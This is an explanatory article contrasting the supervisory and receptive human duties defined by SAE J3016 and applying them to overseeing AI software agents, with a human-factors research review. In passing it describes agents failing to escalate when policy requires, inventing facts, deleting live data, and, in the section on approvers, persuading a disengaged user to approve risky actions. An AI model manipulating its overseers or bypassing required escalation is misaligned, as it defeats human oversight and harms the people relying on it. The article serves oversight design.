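# Watching an Automated System or Answering Its Requests: Two Different Human Duties

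## The two duties as the driving standard defines them

A person who backs up an automated system may have to watch it for as long as it runs and correct it whenever it goes wrong. Or they may be free to attend to other things, as long as they respond when the system sounds an alert or visibly breaks down. Car engineers distinguish carefully between these two duties because a car that steers itself may leave the person in the driver's seat with either one. The same choice comes up wherever people oversee software agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser.

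The most careful definitions come from driving. SAE International, an engineering association, publishes the standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). The human's duty changes from Level 2, where the driver must supervise the system, to Level 3, where the person in the driver's seat need only be receptive, meaning able to turn their attention reliably to a signal when it comes.

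SAE first issued J3016 in January 2014. It took most of its scheme from levels that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute had published the year before, and added a sixth level for full automation. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) describes how the document began as a technical vocabulary and only later covered the roles of people. The April 2021 edition, which SAE wrote jointly with the International Organization for Standardization, is still current. Work on a successor began in August 2023, according to the German standards institute DIN's project page, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

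### What the system does and what it leaves to the person

A person's duty depends on how much of the driving the system does, so SAE International defines the driving precisely. Its term, the "dynamic driving task", covers all the moment-to-moment work of operating a vehicle in traffic. That work includes steering, accelerating and braking, planning manoeuvres, and signalling with lights and horn. It also includes watching the road (detecting and classifying objects and events and preparing to respond to them) and carrying out the response. Choosing a destination or a departure time is not part of the task.

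Level 2 and Level 3 systems differ in whether they can fully watch the road and respond to it. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed at the same time, but it cannot recognise or respond to some events on the road, so the driver has to handle those. Someone in a Level 2 car is therefore still driving, even if their hands and feet don't move for an hour. A Level 3 system performs the whole dynamic driving task, including watching the road and responding to it.

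Every system below Level 5 works only in certain conditions, which SAE calls its operational design domain: the roads, speeds, weather, times of day and traffic for which the manufacturer built the feature. A traffic-jam feature might work only at low speed, in fair weather, on motorways with controlled access. At Level 2 the driver decides when it is appropriate to switch the feature on or off. A Level 3 system will not run outside its domain, and it has to detect when it is about to leave. For example, if a Level 3 motorway feature needs visible lane lines and meets a short stretch where they have worn away, it may carry on without the person's input by using a digital map or following the car ahead, and alert the person only if the lines stay missing.

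The fallback is the response when a system fails or reaches the edge of its domain. A person can perform it by continuing to drive, if the vehicle still works, or by bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot continue. For example, if a Level 3 traffic-jam feature encounters a crash scene it cannot handle, the person takes the wheel and steers around it without needing to stop. If a fault prevents the car from continuing, the person moves it onto the shoulder.

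SAE treats driving and fallback as separate abilities, and Level 3 exists because some systems can drive but cannot reliably perform the fallback. Some Level 3 cars can pull over by themselves when there is an empty shoulder beside them. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee responsible for J3016, told Brooke and Visnic, two editors at SAE's magazine group, that such a car remains at Level 3 because it cannot guarantee the manoeuvre; it might fail on a bridge with no shoulder. Some cars will also stop in their lane if the person ignores the alert. SAE does not count that as the fallback, which was the person's job and which the person failed to do. At Level 4 the system performs the fallback whenever one is necessary, so nobody on board needs to watch or respond. A remote assistant who advises a stuck driverless car does none of the driving.

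### Supervision and receptivity side by side

The table sets out how SAE International divides the work while a Level 2 or Level 3 feature is running.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The person's role | Driver | Fallback-ready user |
| Who steers and controls speed | The system | The system |
| Who watches the road and responds to it | The driver; the system handles only some events | The system |
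| The person's duty | Supervise: monitor the feature and correct it as needed | Stay receptive, and be able to take over |
| What should prompt the person to act | What the driver sees, without waiting for an alert | A takeover request or an evident failure |
| Who checks that conditions suit the system | The driver | The system |
| Who performs the fallback | The driver, at once | The fallback-ready user, who then becomes the driver |

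In SAE's vocabulary, a driver who supervises a feature monitors its performance, responds to anything inappropriate it does, and completes whatever part of the driving it leaves undone. SAE asks readers not to write "monitor" where they mean "supervise". The terms differ because a person could monitor a system and do nothing about what they saw. SAE's example is a driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. In a bend, the driver notices that the system is not holding the gap, and brakes. Supervision here includes both noticing the problem, which is monitoring, and braking.

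SAE defines receptivity as "an aspect of consciousness", the ability to focus one's attention reliably and appropriately in response to a stimulus, and adds that it "is not a form of monitoring". In SAE's examples, a person can become aware of a fire alarm or hear a telephone ring without having been monitoring it. By contrast, a driver using adaptive cruise control must look for problems and may not wait for an alert.

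The two duties therefore differ in what must happen before the person notices a problem. A driver who supervises may get no sign of trouble beyond the trouble itself, such as a gap closing too fast, and will find it only by looking. A receptive person depends on a signal strong enough to reach them when their mind is elsewhere, and they cannot supply that signal themselves. If a fire alarm has a flat battery, it won't alert even receptive office workers. Supervision is also easier for an observer to check because it is an activity, and a passenger can see whether the driver is scanning the road. Receptivity is a state. Closed eyes would reveal its absence, but an observer may not be able to tell whether a man reading a newspaper is receptive until the alert sounds.

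SAE's fallback-ready user must be qualified and able to operate the vehicle, so being awake is not enough. The user must also be receptive to takeover requests and evident failures. A takeover request, which SAE calls a "request to intervene", is an alert from a Level 3 system calling on the person to perform the fallback promptly. An evident failure is a breakdown that a person would notice without watching for it, such as a tyre blow-out, and the user must be receptive to it even if the system gives no alert.

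SAE International does not require a supervising driver to watch the road constantly, though a strict reading of its definitions could suggest that. It accepts that drivers of ordinary cars can sample the road well enough to drive competently while they read road signs, adjust the heating or tune the radio. Its note on this covers every vehicle without a running system of Level 3 or above, so it includes Level 2. The note sets no limit in seconds for a glance away. Wendling did mention a figure to Brooke and Visnic when she gave a feature that alerts the driver after two seconds of inattention as an example of a Level 2 feature that a company might wrongly promise as Level 3.

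Drivers at Levels 0 to 2 must also be receptive to evident vehicle failures, such as a broken tie rod (a link in the steering). A Level 2 driver is therefore supposed to watch the road and the feature, and also notice a breakdown they were not looking for. At Level 3, the person no longer has to watch, but must be able to notice takeover requests as well as evident failures.

The user of a Level 3 system does not have to watch it because the system monitors its own driving. It must determine whether it has failed or is about to leave its operational design domain, issue a timely takeover request in either case, and keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards. It need not monitor every part of the vehicle. A suspension component can break without the system detecting it, and the person who feels the car lurch may be the only safeguard. SAE International therefore makes the user responsible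 for responding to evident failures. For the same reason, a Level 3 system must give up control as soon as the user asks for it, whereas a Level 4 system may keep control until a handover is safe.

Alerts make the two duties easy to confuse, because many Level 2 cars have them too. Wendling gave Brooke and Visnic the example of Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free Level 2 system. She said it does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong, so it monitors the driver's face with a camera and switches off if the driver is not paying enough attention. The driver has to be ready to take over with or without notice, for instance when something falls off the truck ahead. Even if an alert usually comes, the driver cannot relax, because Level 2 systems do not guarantee one.

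Wendling was equally firm in rejecting "Level 2-Plus", a label some suppliers give to features they place between the levels. In her view the label describes nothing, because a company cannot claim that its car does all the driving if the person must keep paying attention in case it errs, since that person is supervising. SAE International likewise rules out fractions such as Level 2.5, because they would blur the division of roles that the levels define. It also does not rank Level 3 or any other level as "better" than those below it, and a Level 3 feature that works only in slow traffic jams may be less of a technical feat than its number suggests.

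### Why a sleeping user still holds the role

J3016 defines roles by the system's design and the instructions given to the user, not by what the user then does. A driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver, and is neglecting the role. A Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep in the driver's seat is no longer receptive, but SAE International still classes that person as the fallback-ready user.

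The label "fallback-ready user" separates a person's duty from how they performed it, which ordinary speech tends to confuse, though it sounds absurd when applied to someone who is plainly not ready. If roles depended on conduct, a driver who dozed off would no longer be a driver and so would have neglected no duty. But the label is not evidence that a person is fit for the role. It describes what the designers expected of them, and many people may be unable to meet that expectation.

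SAE applies the same logic to the machine. The manufacturer assigns a feature's level based on what it knows from design, development and testing, and has to explain the feature's limits to users, typically in the owner's manual. In SAE's view, no test or set of tests could conclusively establish the level, because it reflects what the designers intended. A feature designed for Level 5 does not drop to Level 4 because it cannot handle one particular road.

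A company testing a Level 4 feature on public roads may put a person behind the wheel to watch it and intervene. SAE still classifies the feature as Level 4, because the level describes the production design rather than the trial. In practice, though, the test driver is supervising, and a chart that shows the user of a Level 4 feature as a passenger would badly mislead them. The level is a good guide to what an ordinary customer must do with the finished product, but for anyone else, the instructions they have received matter more.

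The roles do not settle questions of law. SAE describes them as technical and warns that words such as "driver" and "operate" may have separate legal meanings. A user who falls asleep keeps the role, but that does not determine who is liable for a crash.

J3016 is a classification and imposes no requirements. SAE International gives the example of a feature claimed to be Level 4 that sometimes relies on a remote person for the fallback. One may say that the feature is not Level 4, but not that it is "non-compliant" or "unsafe". A manufacturer could therefore match the definition of Level 2 without checking that drivers watch the road, or the definition of Level 3 without checking that users stay awake. SAE discusses monitoring the user as a remedy for misuse and considers it mainly useful at these two levels, but does not require it. *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021), a post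 on the Safe Autonomy blog, argues that a vehicle at either level might be safe, but that one that does the bare minimum for conformance probably is not. That is a fair warning to buyers and regulators, but it would not be a fair criticism of J3016, because SAE never offered the document as a safety standard.

Only governments can make binding rules, and those rules are recent. According to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026), China's standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems takes effect on 1 July 2027 and requires them to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human. The United States is further behind. Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the Department of Transportation was spending $5 million over three years on work with an SAE affiliate, which will collect data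 for the country's first performance standard for automated vehicles.

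## Deciding which duty a person is being given

Someone who takes charge of a software agent often hears only that they are "the human in the loop", which could mean watching the agent, answering it or approving each thing it does. Four questions can pin the duty down, for a car as much as for an agent:

- Who must detect the problem?
- How long is there between detection and harm?
- What does the system do if nobody answers?
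- Can the person do other work meanwhile?

The duty depends on whether the person or the system must detect the problem. A person who has to look for problems is supervising, while one whom the system will alert need only be receptive to the alert. The answer should depend on what the system is guaranteed to detect, because a person whose system misses one failure in ten has to watch for all ten.

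The time before harm shows whether anyone could perform the duty. It has to cover everything the person must do:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act ≤ time until harm

A supervisor's time to respond starts when the first sign of trouble becomes visible, and looking away uses up some of it. A receptive person's time starts with the alert, but they also have to work out what is going on, because they haven't followed the events leading up to it. If the time is too short for an ordinary person, better instructions won't help. The designer has to allow more time, for example by making the system alert earlier or wait for permission, or else protect against the harm without relying on a person.

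The result of leaving a request unanswered shows how much depends on the person. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026), which applies SAE's levels to software, separates Level 3 from Level 4 by who is responsible for the fallback, not by driving skill. If the system stops safely when nobody answers, an inattentive person causes a delay, but if silence leads to harm, the person is a safety component and somebody should test whether they can do the job. Some systems could also treat silence as consent, announcing an action and going ahead unless someone objects. The announcements look like requests, but the person has to be at the screen for every one, so in practice they are supervising.

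The question about other work is a way to check the answers to the rest. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes overseeing agents as a problem of allocating attention, whereas conventional software needed only commands. Attention given to email isn't available for spotting errors. A job description that asks someone to watch an agent while clearing their inbox therefore contradicts itself, and the person will probably attend to the inbox instead of the agent.

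### Four arrangements put through the questions

| | Hands-free lane-centring car | Traffic-jam system that lets the driver read | Coding agent left to run | Agent that stops before every command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must detect the problem? | The driver | The system, apart from evident failures | Often nobody has said | The person, at each stop |
| Time between detection and harm | Possibly a second or two | At least several seconds after the alert | None for some deletions, days for a bug awaiting review | As long as the person takes |
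| If nobody answers | The car may drive on into the hazard | The car may stop in its lane, but a safe stop is not guaranteed | The agent waits if it has asked; otherwise it carries on | The agent waits |
| Other work meanwhile? | No | Yes, if an alert can interrupt it | Yes, and that is usually the point | Only between stops |
| Duty | Supervision | Receptivity | Depends on who must detect the problem | Approval |

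A hands-free car is easy to misclassify because taking your hands off the wheel feels like being relieved of a duty. But a system such as Super Cruise does not guarantee a warning, so the driver still has to watch for problems. In the traffic-jam car, the system detects problems, and the driver may read but not sleep.

The coding agent is harder to place. Anthropic has made "auto mode", which spares users most requests for permission, the default on several plans for its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* presents the company's newer models as practical to leave running for hours on large tasks. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) cites a 25-hour run by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Nobody watches a screen for 25 hours, so a company cannot rely on one person to supervise such a run.

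The user of an agent like this is receptive at best, and only to the problems that the agent reports. A reviewer of the finished code has to find the rest. Faulty code doesn't affect customers until someone deploys it, so a review can catch it in time, but a review cannot help if the agent deletes a live database during the run. The same agent may therefore need a reviewer for its code and, for the database, either an approval gate (a point where the agent halts until a person allows its next action) or no access at all.

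Users also shift between duties without anyone assigning the change. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. They had moved some way from approval towards supervision.

An agent that stops for approval before every command puts the person in a third arrangement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier default of this type, in which Claude Code asked before running commands or modifying files. The person gets a signal, as in the receptive role, but a permission prompt means only that the agent has reached its next step, whereas a car's takeover request means that the car has detected a failure or a limit. The person therefore still has to find any problem, as a supervisor does.

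Suppose that one command in 200 would do damage. If the agent asks for approval before every command, the person learns nothing about a command's risk from being asked, and approving is right 199 times out of 200. Anthropic reports that people stop paying close attention under these conditions, a tendency known as approval fatigue. The arrangement does well on two of the four questions, because the person has unlimited time and the system waits safely for an answer, but it can still fail if the person stops reading the prompts.

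Luo and Leon-Garcia define a human checkpoint as a point where execution pauses for "permission, clarification, or other input", which covers several duties. To tell which duty a person has, it helps to ask what made the agent pause. If a rule stops it at every command, the person is approving. If the agent stops because it has judged that it needs help, which is called escalation, the person answering is receptive. Other rules stop an agent only at certain actions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the examples of deleting a database and making a payment above a set amount. Whoever wrote such a rule did part of the detecting in advance by deciding which actions were dangerous, and the approver has to do the rest.

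### Carrying the distinction from cars to software

Several parts of the driving scheme have reasonable counterparts in software. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) matches the operational design domain to the limits within which an automated policy is valid, and the minimal risk condition to rollback, which restores a system to its last stable state. *Defining AI-Native Systems* adds that a human chooses the destination at every level of driving automation, and that people should likewise keep setting the targets software has to meet.

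The driving analogy is most useful for making clear who must notice a problem. "Human oversight" can describe a person who reads an agent's every action or a person who is asleep but can be reached by phone. Anyone who applies the driving distinction has to say which they mean, then ask whether the agent can notice the problems left to it.

The analogy is also weakest here, because a Level 3 car has to detect its own failures, while an agent may not know that it has erred. If it plans a task around a fact it has made up, it may see nothing wrong with the plan and have no reason to ask for help. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) points out that even an agent instructed to seek approval before consequential actions may struggle to tell which actions are consequential. One of the risks IMDA lists is an agent acting without escalating when company policy required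 it to. Before a person is told that they need only respond to such an agent, somebody should test whether it can tell when to ask.

An agent's mistakes give no physical cues. A driver who isn't watching the road will still feel a tyre blow out, but someone working in another window won't hear or feel an agent delete the wrong folder. That person can rely only on the agent's own messages, unless the company has set up separate alarms, such as a warning when spending passes a limit.

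Speed makes supervision harder too. An agent can run several commands while a person reads the first, so harm may already have happened by the time the supervisor reads about it. Errors can also spread. In an example from IMDA, one agent invents an inventory figure, which causes other agents further along the supply chain to order too much or too little stock. IMDA concludes that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes "impractical at scale", and repeats this in a later edition of the framework.

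A coding agent can usually stop between two commands without making anything worse, whereas a car on a motorway cannot simply stop while its driver thinks. This is why approval gates exist for agents but would be impractical for each turn of a car's steering wheel. Pausing an agent is not always safe, though. It may have taken a customer's payment and not yet placed the order, or moved half the records from one database to another. Rollback helps in these cases only if the completed steps can be undone.

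The ratio of people to machines also differs. A driver receives takeover requests from one car, but an engineer might answer requests from twenty agents. If each agent asks one question an hour and each answer takes four minutes, the engineer has eighty minutes of answering to do every hour, so agents will be left waiting however receptive the engineer is. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* requires, for its Level 3, that the operation behind the system be large enough to absorb the escalations.

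### Scales based on the user's role

Feng and colleagues grade agents by what the user still has to do. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement, and they name five levels after the user's role. To show that the level is a design choice and not a measure of ability, they describe one agent, with the same model and tools, handling the same request at every level. The request is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The last column of the table below sorts the five user roles by duty.

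| The user's role | How the agent works | The user's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (L1) | Helps on request, and carries out none of its own suggestions until the user approves | The work itself, plus approval of each suggestion |
| Collaborator (L2) | Shares the planning and the tasks; the user can take over at any time | Supervision of the agent's share |
| Consultant (L3) | Leads the work and asks for the user's expertise and preferences | Mainly receptivity to its questions |
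| Approver (L4) | Works alone until it meets a blocker or a consequential action | Receptivity to blockers, approval of selected actions |
| Observer (L5) | Works alone throughout; the user has activity logs and an emergency off-switch | Monitoring, with no power to correct |

Asking about other work reveals a problem with the collaborator's job. In the example, the user takes over if the agent loops endlessly on a search or cites papers that don't exist. But the user is also analysing their own datasets, so they have to notice the agent's errors while concentrating on something else.

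Approvers face a different difficulty. An agent whose goals conflict with its user's might gradually persuade a disengaged user to approve risky actions, a problem Feng and colleagues leave as an open question. A car may issue a takeover request too late, but it doesn't try to persuade the driver.

The roles are also ordered differently from SAE's. Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 in a car releases the person from watching, whereas Feng and colleagues put the user who can only watch at the top of their scale, above the one who answers requests. They rank agents by how little the user can affect the work, and an observer can affect it least. The observer's duty is even smaller than a supervisor's because it doesn't include correcting the system. Feng and colleagues say that an L5 agent requires no user involvement, yet they also ask what monitoring a user would need to know when to press the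 off-switch, which can protect people only if someone is watching.

This scale has already spread into guidance. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses all five levels to sort companies' agents by risk. IMDA cites the scale for its own four levels of human involvement, which run from a human who approves every step to one who observes, with a possible later audit. At IMDA's second level, the agent needs approval at significant steps, and the human "can intervene anytime". This gives the human the power to intervene but doesn't specify whether they must watch for a reason to use it, so an organisation that adopts the level still has to decide that. The scale of Feng and colleagues has the same gap, because it names roles after the controls on a user's screen and doesn't specify what the user has to notice.

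### The case against borrowing driving levels

Those who apply SAE's numbered levels to other systems hope to gain the same clarity. *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) makes the argument well. "Self-driving" once covered everything from driver assistance to high autonomy, and SAE's J3016 standard gave users, manufacturers, regulators and insurers a common language by stating who was responsible for what. The survey argues that similar levels for data agents would do the same.

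Some scales for AI agents have borrowed SAE's level numbers without the human duties attached to them. SAE's Level 3 is the first level at which the person may stop supervising. In *Data Agents* (2026), whose levels J3016 inspired, Level 3 agents run entire data pipelines "under human supervision", which ends only at Level 4. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) also adapts SAE's scale, but its third-level agent relies on a person's input for critical decisions, whereas a Level 3 car makes all the driving decisions until it asks for help. An engineer who hears that an agent is "Level 3" could reasonably conclude that they should watch it, give input on its critical decisions, or wait for it to ask for help.

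Level 2 doesn't identify a single duty either. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) compares coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot to SAE's Level 2, where the human must supervise constantly. But a developer who accepts or rejects a block of code written by an assistant is doing something closer to approval. Level 2 of *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* is labelled "supervised", but it also describes approval, since the system recommends actions and a human decides on each one. A comparison of scales in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) puts three duties in a single row: being the fallback for a car, overseeing the execution of a plan, and having the chance to veto an action.

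Another objection is that SAE starts with the system rather than the person. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) calls SAE's perspective "AI-first" and offers a Human Agency Scale, which runs from tasks that need no human involvement (H1) to tasks where the agent needs it continuously to function (H5). The scale is a better starting point for deciding which work to automate, but it doesn't settle whether a person's duty is to watch or to approve, because continuous involvement could mean either.

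A single ladder of autonomy levels also leaves out the stakes. J3016 can omit them because any car can kill someone. The harm agents can do varies far more, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate an agent's effect on the world separately from its autonomy. They distinguish a financial adviser that can only recommend trades from one that can execute transactions worth millions. Feng and colleagues show that agents with different levels of autonomy can also pose similar risks. An agent that needs a person's approval to earn revenue is about as risky as one that earns it unaided if the approval is a simple click.

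Finally, a carmaker fixes a feature's level when it designs the feature, while a user can change an agent's level within a minute. Claude Code has had a setting that turns off every permission prompt, so the same product can put its user in different arrangements on the same day, and a level assigned to the product would soon be out of date.

These objections are strong enough that organisations should drop the numbers but keep asking who must notice a problem. An engineer assigned "Level 3 oversight" has to guess what her duties are. An instruction based on the four questions could specify that she need not read the agent's log, that the agent will page her if its tests fail twice and wait for her reply, that the agent cannot access the live database, and that a named colleague will review the code for anything the tests miss.

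## Supervising a car that steers itself

A Level 2 driver has to watch the system as well as the road, which means predicting from second to second what the system will do. Without some idea of whether the car is about to deal with a problem itself, the driver can't tell whether to step in.

When a lorry has stopped in the lane ahead, an ordinary driver sees it and brakes, but a Level 2 driver has to judge whether the system has detected it too. At 60 mph, the car covers 88 feet for every second the driver waits to find out. If the system usually starts braking five seconds before it would reach a stopped vehicle, a driver used to that timing won't suspect anything until the five-second mark passes without any braking, and then has less than five seconds to understand what has happened and act. The safe course is to brake before knowing whether it is necessary, which means overruling a system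 that is nearly always right.

### Why people stop watching

People supervised automated systems long before cars could steer themselves. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, where designers had automated normal running and left operators to monitor the controls and take over when something went wrong. She found it ironic that designers automate because they think people are unreliable, then leave people whatever tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, whether or not those tasks suit people.

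People are particularly bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's vigilance research, in which people watched a clock-like dial for rare irregular jumps of its pointer. She wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. She concluded that watching for unlikely faults is humanly impossible and that an automatic alarm has to do it, though somebody must then notice when the alarm stops working.

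Traffic and bends give a driver more reason to keep looking than a dial gives the person monitoring it, so the half-hour limit may not apply exactly to driving. In a Level 2 car, the rare event is a mistake by the system, and a driver could keep looking at the road long after they have stopped looking for mistakes. According to the evidence collected in *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, drivers in hands-off Level 2 cars also spread their gaze more widely, look less at the centre of the road and glance less often at the areas that matter for safety.

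Vigilance declines because sustained watching is hard. Complacency is a separate problem, in which a person checks less because earlier checks found nothing wrong. This is understandable, because a driver who has watched the car take five hundred bends correctly has good evidence about the next one. But that evidence is about how often the system fails, not how badly the driver will be hurt when it does. The two problems also need different remedies, since a rest stop may restore a tired driver's vigilance but won't stop a rested driver who trusts the car from looking away.

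Bainbridge had little faith in the usual ways of forcing attention. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Staging extra failures to keep operators alert would only teach them to distrust the system. She also pointed out that operators have to check a computer that the company installed because it does the job better than they do. Skills fade too, so an operator who has only watched for months may be out of practice when something goes wrong. She suggested a short spell of manual control in each shift, and a driver can easily do the same by switching the system off now and then. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

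More than thirty years later, Strauch (2017), who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), judged that research and accident investigations had still not resolved these problems. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that the standard remedies, including training and procedures, can also enlarge the problem they address. An experiment at Volvo had already given some reason to doubt that training helps.

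### Drivers who looked at the hazard and hit it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, put 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on developing automation, into a car that steered and kept its distance almost perfectly. On a test track with no other traffic, each driver followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h (43 mph) for half an hour. An obstacle, either a car-shaped balloon or a full rubbish bag, was in the lane. Drivers could see it from a curve 14 seconds before they would reach it. The car in front then hid it until swerving around it about three seconds before the driver would reach it.

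The researchers ran this three times, each time with more help for the driver.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 30 | 16 | 60 |
| Instruction | Brief: the car can drive the whole route, but supervise it | A two-page manual on the driver's responsibility and the car's limits | A 30-minute class, with videos of situations the car could not handle |
| Reminders | None | Warnings for looking away | Warnings for looking away; for half the drivers, also for taking hands off the wheel |
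| Did the car brake for the obstacle? | Yes | No | No |
| Result | 6 of 30 steered away | 5 of 16 crashed | 16 of 60 crashed |

Without reminders, drivers' attention lapsed quickly. Every driver in the first experiment looked away from the road for more than two seconds, and 11 of the 30 did so for more than eight. One driver looked at the middle of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds, and another was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Reminders largely prevented these lapses. In the second experiment, nobody looked away for more than eight seconds.

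But 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) in the second and third experiments still hit the obstacle. All five who hit the bag in the second experiment had their eyes on the road ahead throughout the last five seconds. Holding the wheel made no measurable difference either. In the third experiment, the car reminded 30 drivers to hold the wheel, and nine of them crashed, seven while holding it. Of the 30 drivers who got no reminder, seven crashed.

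Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to drivers' expectations. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, and the others at 3.8. Of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment, 11 realised too late that they would have to act. Between a day and two weeks earlier, they had attended a class that included a film of the car failing to detect an obstacle, but half an hour of faultless driving seems to have outweighed the class. An earlier failure didn't protect drivers either. In the second experiment, the car had drifted into the next lane fifteen minutes before the bag appeared, and six of the 16 drivers had let it drift.

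The 28% is not a reliable estimate for public roads, because the drivers knew they were in a trial, with staff in the car, and a few said afterwards that hitting the target probably wouldn't have been dangerous. Nobody drove the route manually, so the experiments cannot show how many people would have hit the obstacle unaided. Looking away still mattered. In the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed glanced off the road during the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash. The experiments do establish that some people can look at a hazard, with their hands on the wheel, and wait for the car to act.

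*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator experiment that did include manual driving, offers some support for this. When a hazard materialised, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later with the Level 2 system on, and had less time left before a collision. The delay does not seem to have come from seeing hazards late. The researchers found only one significant difference in how soon drivers first looked, in a pedestrian scenario where the hazard never materialised, and they suspected it was due to chance.

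### When a better system gives no gain

Trust that grows with reliability can cancel out the benefit of reliability. The relation is simple:

missed failures per mile = failures per mile × chance that the driver misses one

Suppose a system needs one intervention every 1,000 miles, or about every 17 hours at 60 mph, and the driver misses one in 20 of them. Engineers then make the system ten times more reliable, so that it needs an intervention once every 167 hours.

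| | Miles between failures | Hours of watching between failures | Driver misses | Miles between missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 1,000 | 17 | 1 in 20 | 20,000 |
| Ten times better, driver as attentive as before | 10,000 | 167 | 1 in 20 | 200,000 |
| Ten times better, driver misses ten times as often | 10,000 | 167 | 1 in 2 | 20,000 |

In the last row, the engineers' work has not made the car any safer. The people in the car probably would not know this, because their system now goes wrong so rarely.

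This effect has a limit, because drivers can't miss more than every failure. If drivers of the original system already missed 28% of failures, as on the Volvo track, a missed failure would occur about every 3,600 miles. With the improved system, a missed failure would occur only every 10,000 miles even if nobody were watching. A tenfold improvement can therefore lose its whole value only if drivers were missing fewer than one failure in ten to begin with. One failure every 10,000 miles is still far too many for an unsupervised car. Victor and colleagues cite an estimate that Swedish drivers cover 39 million kilometres, about 24 million miles, for each crash that causes severe or fatal injury. Few failures would end that badly, but the gap is so large that, for a long stretch of its development, a system will be too unreliable to leave unsupervised but reliable enough to make its driver less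 attentive.

The chance that a driver will miss a failure is also very hard to measure. In a 12,000-mile road trial, drivers would need to intervene about 12 times with the original system and perhaps once with the improved one. Researchers therefore count glances, hand positions and responses to warnings, which are much more frequent. Carmakers use similar signs to monitor drivers.

### What the car can measure

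Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) note in *Finding windows of opportunity* that no car can detect what a driver is thinking, and they describe what cars measure instead. Some sense torque, the turning force on the steering wheel. Others have touch sensors in the wheel, or cameras that follow the driver's eyes or head. Torque is a poor guide because the sensor registers nothing unless the driver moves the wheel, so a hand resting lightly on it looks the same as no hand.

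The researchers, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body that insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, in 2020 Model 3 cars. Autopilot relied on torque at the time. When it detected no steering force, its warnings escalated as follows, although it could skip stages:

1. A small icon of grey hands on a wheel appears with a message to apply slight turning force, and a blue light flashes.
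2. The hands turn red, the light flashes faster and a short tone sounds.
3. Two short tones sound.
4. A large red icon appears with a continuous tone, the car slows down, and the driver loses access to automatic steering for the rest of the trip.

Carmakers usually start with gentle warnings to avoid annoying drivers or startling them into swerving. They add sound because a driver who is looking elsewhere won't see a message on a screen. UN Regulation 171 requires escalating warnings in driver-assistance systems of this kind in the countries that apply it.

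A warning can also give the driver more to do. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes one driver who forgot to nudge the wheel during a phone call until the car shut the system off, and another who found it hard to prove their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off.

IIHS now rates the safeguards in individual models. InsuranceNewsNet's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* describes how IIHS engineers try to defeat the monitoring. They block the camera, hide the driver's face, look down and take their hands off the wheel. In hands-free cars they also hold a foam block about the size of a phone. Autobody News reported that, after the first round, Alexandra Mueller of IIHS said many vehicles did not adequately monitor whether the driver was looking at the road or prepared to take control.

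These are sensible tests, and a buyer should prefer a car that passes them. But they check eyes and hands, and the Volvo drivers who stared at the rubbish bag until they hit it would have passed a good camera's check. To affect what drivers believe, a designer probably has to change the driving itself. Some systems allow cooperative steering, in which the driver can make small corrections without switching the system off. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, people whose cars worked this way were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would stay hands-free at moments most people would find tense. Nobody observed what they did, but the result fits the advice of Victor and colleagues, who concluded that designers should either build automation that doesn't rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in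 charge.

### What a month of use does to attention

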